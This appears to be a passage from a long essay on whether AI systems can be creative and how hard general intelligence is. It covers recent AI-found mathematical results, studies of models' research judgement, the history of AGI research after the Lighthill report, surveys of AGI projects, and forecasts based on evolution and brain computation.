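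Goertzel replied the same year that nobody needs a complete theory of creativity to build a creative system, and blamed the lack of AGI on practical problems such as the integration bottleneck. His view has good precedents, such as farmers breeding better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Deutsch's genetic argument also supports Goertzel, because evolution produced human creativity without any philosophical understanding. Deutsch could answer that evolution took billions of years, and that engineers need a theory to find a shorter route.

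Language models offer a fairly direct test of this disagreement, because developers train them with recorded human experience and rewards, the approach Deutsch dismissed. Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas, because mathematicians can usually tell whether a result is new and correct.

### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a line give 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid gives 180. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in a large grid and shrinking the grid so that this distance became one unit. Before shrinking, a point well inside the grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 12 at distance 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²), and 36 at distance 65.

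With larger grids and carefully chosen distances, the number of neighbours per point grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Formally, he conjectured that if the largest possible number of pairs is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the guaranteed number of neighbours per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10^21, but it eventually exceeds the number in a square grid with as many points.

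The proof treats points as numbers. For example, the point (*a*, *b*) on a square grid becomes *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect stayed within this number system and used more and more primes, each of which gives extra ways of reaching the same distance. The model's construction keeps the set of primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. Each system forms a grid in many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives points with many pairs one unit apart.

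OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. So people chose the problem, checked the answer and later simplified the proof, but they didn't guide the search.

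Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He thought of using larger and larger number systems, but such constructions often fail and are hard to reason about. Sawin explains that the natural first step is discouraging because any single number system gives roughly the result that Erdős already had. Thomas Bloom adds that someone had to know the relevant number theory and make the effort to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed. He credits the model's success to its patience and wide technical knowledge.

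Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later had the same idea. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave it the problem but no internet access. After 15 rounds, in which the harness carried forward partial results and failed attempts, the model produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's model was just lucky, although the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false and therefore worth attacking.

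### A formula short enough for a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The mathematician Melissa Lee explains in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that a map never folds or crushes the space around a point if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, was that another polynomial map can always reverse such a map.

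On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but substitution shows that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places.

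In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification", but he thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. For a map like this one to have a constant determinant, up to 1,329 quantities must cancel to zero. The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust.

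It is less clear how much people guided this search. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and Alpöge had spent years using algorithms on similar ones. When Lee wrote her article in July, Alpöge hadn't published his prompts or the model's output.

Somebody had checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, by the next morning, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with a different proof checker. But the formula came without an explanation. Mathew said one could check that it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

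Mathematicians had an explanation for the counterexample within days. Tao's version starts with the cubic polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), written as a linear factor times a quadratic one. Any of the three brackets can be the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the factors change only slightly, the roots 1, 2 and 3 also move only slightly, and it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The hard part is finding a set of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can prove that one exists, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

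AI helped with the explaining. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) notes that Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric account a day after the announcement. By the end of July, Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, had used the idea to construct counterexamples in every higher dimension, with Fable helping on the proofs. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how someone could have found one with elementary mathematics and no AI.

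### How new were the ideas?

Most of the unit distance proof is combinational creativity. Alon and colleagues trace its main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory, some of which had already led to uses in coding theory and sphere packing. The model's new step was to let the number system grow. This step also partly resembles Kekulé's, because it drops an assumption that had seemed part of the problem. One of the nine, Arul Shankar, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

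Another, Melanie Matchett Wood, is more cautious. She believes a group of experts with the right knowledge would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert with no hints could try every series, but the number of series doubles with each added yes-or-no hint. Ten hints give 1,024 series, and thirty give more than a billion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which required several surprising ideas.

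When Gowers first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and felt relieved the next morning. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. The Jacobian result was also a counterexample. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University as saying that the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials".

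That comfort lasted about six months, until 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is about two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, differing only in that half of the determinant's products have minus signs.

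Those minus signs allow a short cut, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable short cut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

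One lucky example can't prove this kind of theorem, because the proof has to rule out every possible short cut. That makes the proof much harder to dismiss than a counterexample, though it's too early to know whether its methods will help with other problems.

These results count heavily against Deutsch. Machines trained in a way he thought hopeless have produced ideas that experts had missed for decades, and no philosophical breakthrough came first. Goertzel was right that people could build a creative system without a complete theory of creativity. Deutsch's supporters can still say that solving a famous problem, which somebody else has already posed, is different from creating a new explanation of the world.

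### Choosing problems and judging ideas

People had chosen all three of these problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. In July Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they ask are all boring, obviously true or obviously false (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

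Buzzard was giving an impression, but a few experiments have measured something similar. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, Astra, scored below it.

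With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guesswork. The rerun shows that models which excel at mathematics haven't clearly improved at this task, but it used too few pairs to show that newer models have worse judgement than older ones.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a much larger sample. Six models read research papers up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and general methods, but rarely the same concrete approaches. A proposal that matched no paper might be original, so experts also compared proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that no human paper resembled. Epoch AI likewise found that models tended to reuse existing ideas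 when it gave them its own research tasks.

However, agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement. A year ago, most experts would probably have called searching for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture a poor use of time, and they would have been wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on *TASTE* whenever it disagreed with them. But this can't explain scores near chance unless experts are wrong about half the time.

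### Does success depend on automatic checking?

In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden predicted that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. Evaluation is easier in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof.

If one idea in 1,000 is right, a system that generates 5,000 ideas and checks them perfectly has a better than 99% chance of finding a right one. If the check instead accepts every right idea but also 1% of the wrong ones, the system would accept about 5 right ideas and 50 wrong ones, so about nine in ten of the accepted ideas would be wrong.

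The same contrast appears within AI safety research. The AI agents that outdid 28 experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour in small models had a score that showed whether each idea worked. Models judging the proposals in *TASTE* had no such score.

But a correct result doesn't always need an automatic check. OpenAI's model wrote the unit distance proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and people checked it. That was easy because the simplified argument takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says people might have been less willing to check a longer one. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which mathematicians now call the "Mathpocalypse", according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. Readers have to check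 the rest by hand, and there are too many to check quickly.

Success seems to require a clear standard that somebody can apply with reasonable effort, whether or not a computer does it. Developers use automatic checkers in training, so some of the models' skill at informal proofs may come from practice on problems with checkable answers. There is no such standard for judging a new definition or a good question, because its value may become clear only after years of work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Tsimerman's picture of an AI oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions, so people would still have to decide what to ask. Gowers thinks this division of labour won't last, and guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

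*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment proposed by Peter Sarnak that could help settle this question. An AI system would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers, given only its elementary statement. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of new theory, so a system without access to that theory would have to invent a replacement or find a very different route. The final proof would be easy to check, but the system would get no feedback along the way about which new concepts were worth developing. The test is hard to run fairly because any model trained on modern mathematics has already been exposed to the theory Deligne used.

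## Why did so few researchers work on general intelligence, and what changed?

For most of AI's history, very few people tried to build a machine that could learn anything or invent new theories. The founders had this aim, but most of the field turned to narrower tasks when it proved too hard. Wang and Goertzel explain in the *Introduction* to a 2012 book on AGI theory that the failure of projects such as the General Problem Solver made researchers wary of similarly ambitious work. Wang dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s.

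### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the original aim came under direct attack. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities, was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for a review to help it decide what to support. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, was new to AI and spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, with comments from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

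Lighthill approved of automating particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, and of using computers to model the brain. He was much more doubtful about the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", though it also included programs for language and common-sense problem solving. This was the part of AI closest to general intelligence, and he thought that without it AI was hardly a single subject.

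Lighthill's evidence was a long list of disappointments. Governments and companies had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, as the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966. Expensive attempts to recognise ordinary speech had also failed. Yet in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to tell him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person might be possible in the 1980s.

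Lighthill blamed many of these failures on the combinatorial explosion, which faster computers can barely offset. Suppose a program searches for proofs and can apply any of 10 rules at each step. There are 100,000 possible proofs with 5 steps and 10 billion with 10 steps. A computer 1,000 times as fast would let the program search only three steps further in the same time.

Programs did better when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject. For example, DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements because its programmers had carefully studied how the two are related. Lighthill concluded that automation succeeded only with this kind of specialised knowledge, and that attempts at general methods had failed. He called this a serious setback for the more extreme versions of AI, since the programs relied on what people had already worked out.

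He was right about the explosion, and the programs of his time gave him good reason to doubt general methods. But he underestimated what machines could learn. He thought they could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach". Neural networks now recognise both handwriting and speech with a large vocabulary. They still depend on human knowledge, as DENDRAL did, but they learn it from text, pictures and recordings, so nobody has to write it out for each subject.

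An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council. AI research lost money as well as prestige, because the council funded so much university research. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until September 1982.

Lighthill's report can't explain the retreat everywhere, since American researchers had other sources of money and also moved towards narrow problems. Lighthill wrote that most people in the field already felt disappointed. His report probably sped up a change that was under way, and it made that change official in Britain.

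### Why researchers stayed away

Writers on this history agree that general intelligence proved very difficult to build. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why so few researchers worked on it, because plenty of mathematicians and physicists choose very hard problems. The other explanations concern rewards and reputation. Much of the evidence for them comes from AGI researchers, who wanted more people to join them and had reason to feel overlooked.

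One explanation is that narrow work produced results a researcher could measure, publish and sell. *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, quotes a well-known textbook that welcomed AI researchers' shift to relying more on theorems and experiments than on intuition, and to working on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang and his co-authors think the field gave up its subject for "manageable" goals. Both accounts describe a field that had come to reward the kind of result narrow work could supply, though they disagree about whether the change was good.

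Lighthill's survey offers some support from outside the AGI community. Besides DENDRAL, he described a British firm that used conventional methods to write profitable software for analysing microscope images. A general system might do nothing useful for years, yet it had to compete with products like these for funding. These examples show that narrow work paid, but not how many researchers chose it for that reason.

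Research on general intelligence also had a bad reputation. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine, although known science rules out perpetual motion but not AGI. In 2007 Goertzel said that many academics were more interested in general and even superhuman AI than they liked to admit to their colleagues. Wang says the subject became "less taboo" between about 2004 and 2007.

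All three men were promoting AGI, so their testimony isn't neutral. But there is a similar sign from government. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) mentions that a series of events on AI sponsored by the Obama White House in 2016 avoided any association with AGI. Officials who wanted people to take AI policy seriously apparently thought such an association would make that harder.

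Researchers also couldn't easily show partial progress, and they had different goals. Wang distinguishes projects that copy the structure of the brain, projects that imitate human behaviour, and projects that aim to solve practical problems. Others try to reproduce mental functions such as memory and planning, or start from a principle of rational action. A more accurate model of brain cells is progress for the first group, but it may not be progress for a team working on logic. These differences are visible in the published projects, so this explanation doesn't rely only on researchers' accounts of their motives.

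The appeal of clean theorems explains much less. Universal agents such as AIXI did attract some mathematically minded researchers, who produced most of the field's exact results. But the 2020 survey lists AIXI as one project out of 72, so this work can't have drawn many people away from the rest of AGI research. At most, it explains why so much of the mathematics concerned agents with unlimited computing power, which was half of Goertzel's complaint.

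Waiting may also have been sensible. Goertzel's own early programs suffered from weak hardware, and the systems that eventually showed broad ability needed far more computing power and text than anyone had in 1973 or even 2007. A researcher who spent those years improving neural networks for image recognition may have done more for general intelligence than one who designed a complete mind.

### Counting a small field

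In his 2007 article, Goertzel guessed that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference, or 2.5%, were interested in discussing human-level intelligence. Talking about a subject is much easier than working on it. He still considered this progress, because five years earlier mainstream conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the subject.

The people who did work on AGI began to organise in the same period. In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, the president of his company Novamente, held a workshop that about 40 researchers attended. It brought university and industry researchers together with futurists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wang says the participants disagreed about what AGI was and how to build it, but agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Because the mainstream didn't share this view, they started their own conference series in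 2008 and their own journal in 2009.

The first systematic count came a decade after the workshop. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, and a 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72. Both surveys came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation. The researchers searched the AGI journal and conference papers, earlier surveys and the web. In 2020 they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code. They counted a project as active if it had released any visible update, even a blog post, in the previous three years.

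The rise from 45 to 72 looks like growth of 60%, but almost all of it came from the better search. Fitzgerald and colleagues used what they had found to recount the projects of 2017, and the total for that year rose to 70:

| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
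| Projects in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |

Between 2017 and 2020, 13 general intelligence projects stopped and 15 started, so the total hardly changed. Companies' share of the projects grew and universities' share shrank, mainly because the leaders of several academic projects moved to other work or retired. The field isn't well established, since a project can end when one professor leaves.

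The total is a lower bound, because the researchers relied on public information and searched mostly in English. They found six projects that had been active in 2017 but had left no public trace at the time, and they thought a similar number might be hidden in 2020. Many groups said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it, and the survey listed those separately.

The projects also varied widely in size, but the survey counted each as one, whether it was DeepMind or a programmer with a GitHub page. Most were small or medium-sized, which in this survey meant up to about 30 full-time staff, and some had fewer than five. The largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest. DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss-based projects that aimed to simulate the brain stood out.

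Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. This was the biggest gap in their count. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and they would have dominated the results. The choice was reasonable, but it means the survey counted people who said they were aiming for general intelligence rather than people whose work would lead to it. Fitzgerald and colleagues found little change in the field in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released.

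### What changed

In 2007, Goertzel predicted a "renaissance" of AGI research within 5 to 15 years, and thought one exciting announcement would be enough to make the field "really explode". OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, at the end of that period.

He was broadly right about the explosion, but it took more than one announcement. Wang traces the revival of hopes for human-level AI to progress in deep learning from 2012 onwards, followed by AlphaGo and then ChatGPT. The explosion also happened largely outside the community that Goertzel had helped to found. Pennachin and Goertzel had allowed for this in the mid-2000s, when they wrote that AGI might arrive through methods "totally unrelated" to those in their book. Wang complains that many people now think AGI and large language models are the same thing, and have never heard of the alternatives.

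By 2023, companies were openly pursuing the aim that academics had once been shy of admitting. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the leading companies with the stated goal of building AGI, which it defines as systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Goertzel had defined AGI slightly differently, in terms of adapting to new situations, and he disliked the phrase "human-level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low.

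Predicting AGI risked making a researcher look foolish in 2007, but by 2025 it could help a chief executive raise money. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune observed that such predictions help to justify the spending.

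Researchers had preferred narrow work because they could measure, publish and sell it. Language models helped to reverse this preference by making all three possible for general work too. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text, and an improvement usually helps with many tasks at once. Half-finished general systems had been useless to customers, but a language model that is only partly reliable can still draft letters and write code, so revenue from each model can help to pay for the next.

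In his 2017 survey, Baum called this situation "profit-R&D synergy", meaning that long-term research on AGI also makes money in the short term. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the growing number of company projects might be an early sign of it, although they said general excitement about AI could also explain the increase. Later spending makes the first explanation look stronger, but investors may also be betting on future profits that may never come.

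The shift to companies also changed who could take part. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that more AI researchers now work in companies because they can get the hardware there, and asks what role is left for universities. Academics who wanted to study general intelligence in the 2000s risked their reputations, but the main obstacle for those who want to train a leading model today is a lack of computers.

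### What researchers still neglect

More money has not produced a matching theory of general systems with limited resources. Legg called for work in that direction in 2006, but the gap between the mathematical ideal and practical deep learning remains. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, makes the related complaint in TechSpot that companies have invested vast sums in scaling up their models without a comparable effort to understand them.

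One likely reason is that developers can make progress without such a theory. A company can improve its model by training several versions and testing them, and its customers don't ask for proof that it used its computing power as well as possible. The same incentives that once favoured narrow systems now favour building general systems rather than explaining them.

Less popular designs face a similar problem. The AGI conferences still take place, and Wang still lists projects based on logic, models of human thinking and detailed theories of the brain. But a new design has to compete with language models that have had years of investment, so even a promising one may look like a failure at first. These designs might not work even with more money, though, and several have had decades to show results.

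The AAAI report includes the best available evidence of what researchers outside the leading companies wanted. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and surveyed the association's wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

Van der Weij reports on the forum LessWrong that 77% of respondents prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. So the enthusiasm of company leaders had not spread to most of this group. But the two aims are compatible, and a researcher who wants AGI only if it is safe could choose the first answer.

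The result about scaling attracted the most attention. According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told AFP much the same about language models a month earlier. Someone can think that scaling is necessary and still expect AGI to need a further idea, so Gizmodo went too far in taking the report to mean that the field was pursuing AGI in the wrong way.

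The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people either, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was as low as 31%, the result came from fewer than 150 people, who may have had stronger views than the rest. AAAI gives this warning about its results on physical AI.

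About 62% of the respondents who answered the question thought that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on the older approach of explicit rules and logic. Since then, models built mainly on neural networks have proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, sometimes using symbolic programs to check their work. This makes it look doubtful that half the system must be symbolic, at least for mathematics.

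It is harder to say whether the majority were wrong about scaling. "Current approaches" in early 2025 already included using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and developers have since improved training methods and harnesses as well as using more computing power. If one of these systems comes to count as AGI, people will still disagree about how much scale contributed.

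## How well have people predicted the difficulty?

The AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI were, in effect, predicting how hard the problem is. People have made such predictions since the 1950s. With no general system to study, they have had to argue from evolution, the brain's computing power or what experts expect.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, might be able to build it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

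Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two versions of the argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. On their deliberately high estimate, the world contains about 10^25 neurons at any time, and a simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take about 10^37 operations a second. With cruder or more detailed models of neurons, their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44.

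Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations a second. That is ten billion times too slow even for the lowest figure. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

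In the other version of the argument, engineers can use any method. This version takes evolution's success as evidence that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, which would be a mistake if evolution on Earth was exceptionally lucky.

We can't rule out such luck just by noticing that we exist. Among a million planets with life, intelligence might appear on all of them if it evolves easily, or on only one if it is extremely hard to evolve. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it appeared. The same holds in Shulman and Bostrom's example of a hard case, where intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000.

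Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then not evidence either way, because every observer would find that intelligence had evolved, whether that was easy or hard.

Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal. In the example, this shifts the odds by a million to one towards easy evolution. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard case by 1,000 to 1, the odds would still be 1,000 to 1 against it. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that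 they exist.

Those who reject the second assumption need evidence we wouldn't be bound to see just because we exist. Octopuses provide some. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. We would still be here if none of these animals had become clever, so the path from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain probably didn't need extraordinary luck. But neurons seem to have evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

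The timing also helps. Suppose intelligence requires *n* steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish by time *t* in a habitable period *T* is about:

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Evolution on Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce human intelligence and had perhaps 1.1 billion left. If this required seven highly improbable steps, about a fifth of the planets where intelligence evolved would have finished as early as Earth did. If it required 100, fewer than one in a billion would have. Evolution could therefore have depended on a handful of these steps, but almost certainly not on hundreds. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

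The physicist Brandon Carter was gloomier, arguing from the same dates that most planets like Earth probably never produce intelligent life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history than we did.

The argument from evolution is therefore moderate evidence that engineers can build a general system, but it doesn't show how much work they would need. The success of language models is a weak test of the argument, because developers trained them on text by people who were already intelligent rather than rerunning evolution or searching for intelligence from scratch.

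### Comparing computers with brains

Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of his next book, he started with the retina, which processes about ten million-point images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

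In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He was about right on the speed. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for around $2,000 that does roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, though these aren't quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted.

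Later estimates of the brain's speed are similar but very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a report described by Coefficient Giving, a research funder. He thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. Both figures assume the right software, which he said "may be very hard to create".

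Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to include the cost of finding the software by estimating the computation needed to *train* a model. Her target was "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In outline, her main calculation was:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model does per second of experience. She put it at about 10^16 operations, based on the brain. *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H* is the length of each example in seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That might be one word for a model that predicts text, but years for one that runs a company. Examples of 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) and an *N* of 10^14 give 3 × 10^34 operations, her middle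 estimate for examples of medium length.

Cotra didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she gave weights to six of them. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

| Comparison | Operations needed (middle estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short examples (up to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
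| Brain-like network, medium examples (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long examples (up to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. She arrived at a 50% chance by 2052 and about 8% before 2030.

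Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, compares her assumptions with what happened. "Effective compute" here means the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. With Epoch AI's more recent figures for chips and training costs, the comparison looks like this:

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Estimate from later data |
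|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4 times, after a rapid rise to 2025 | 3.5 times |
| Effective compute overall | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

A millionfold increase in effective compute takes about 11 years at the growth rate she expected, but less than 6 years at the rate estimated later. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

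Cotra's biggest error was about algorithmic progress, the part she said she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones that researchers have already worked on extensively. Using the newer growth figures in a successor to her model moves its forecast date for AGI to about 2030.

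These corrections concern how fast developers are progressing. Estimates of how much computation they need are harder to check. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since. Better algorithms make each operation several hundred times as effective, so today's leading models are at very roughly 10^30 on Cotra's scale. They have passed her lowest comparison but have not yet had the effect of an industrial revolution, and they are still well short of her other comparisons.

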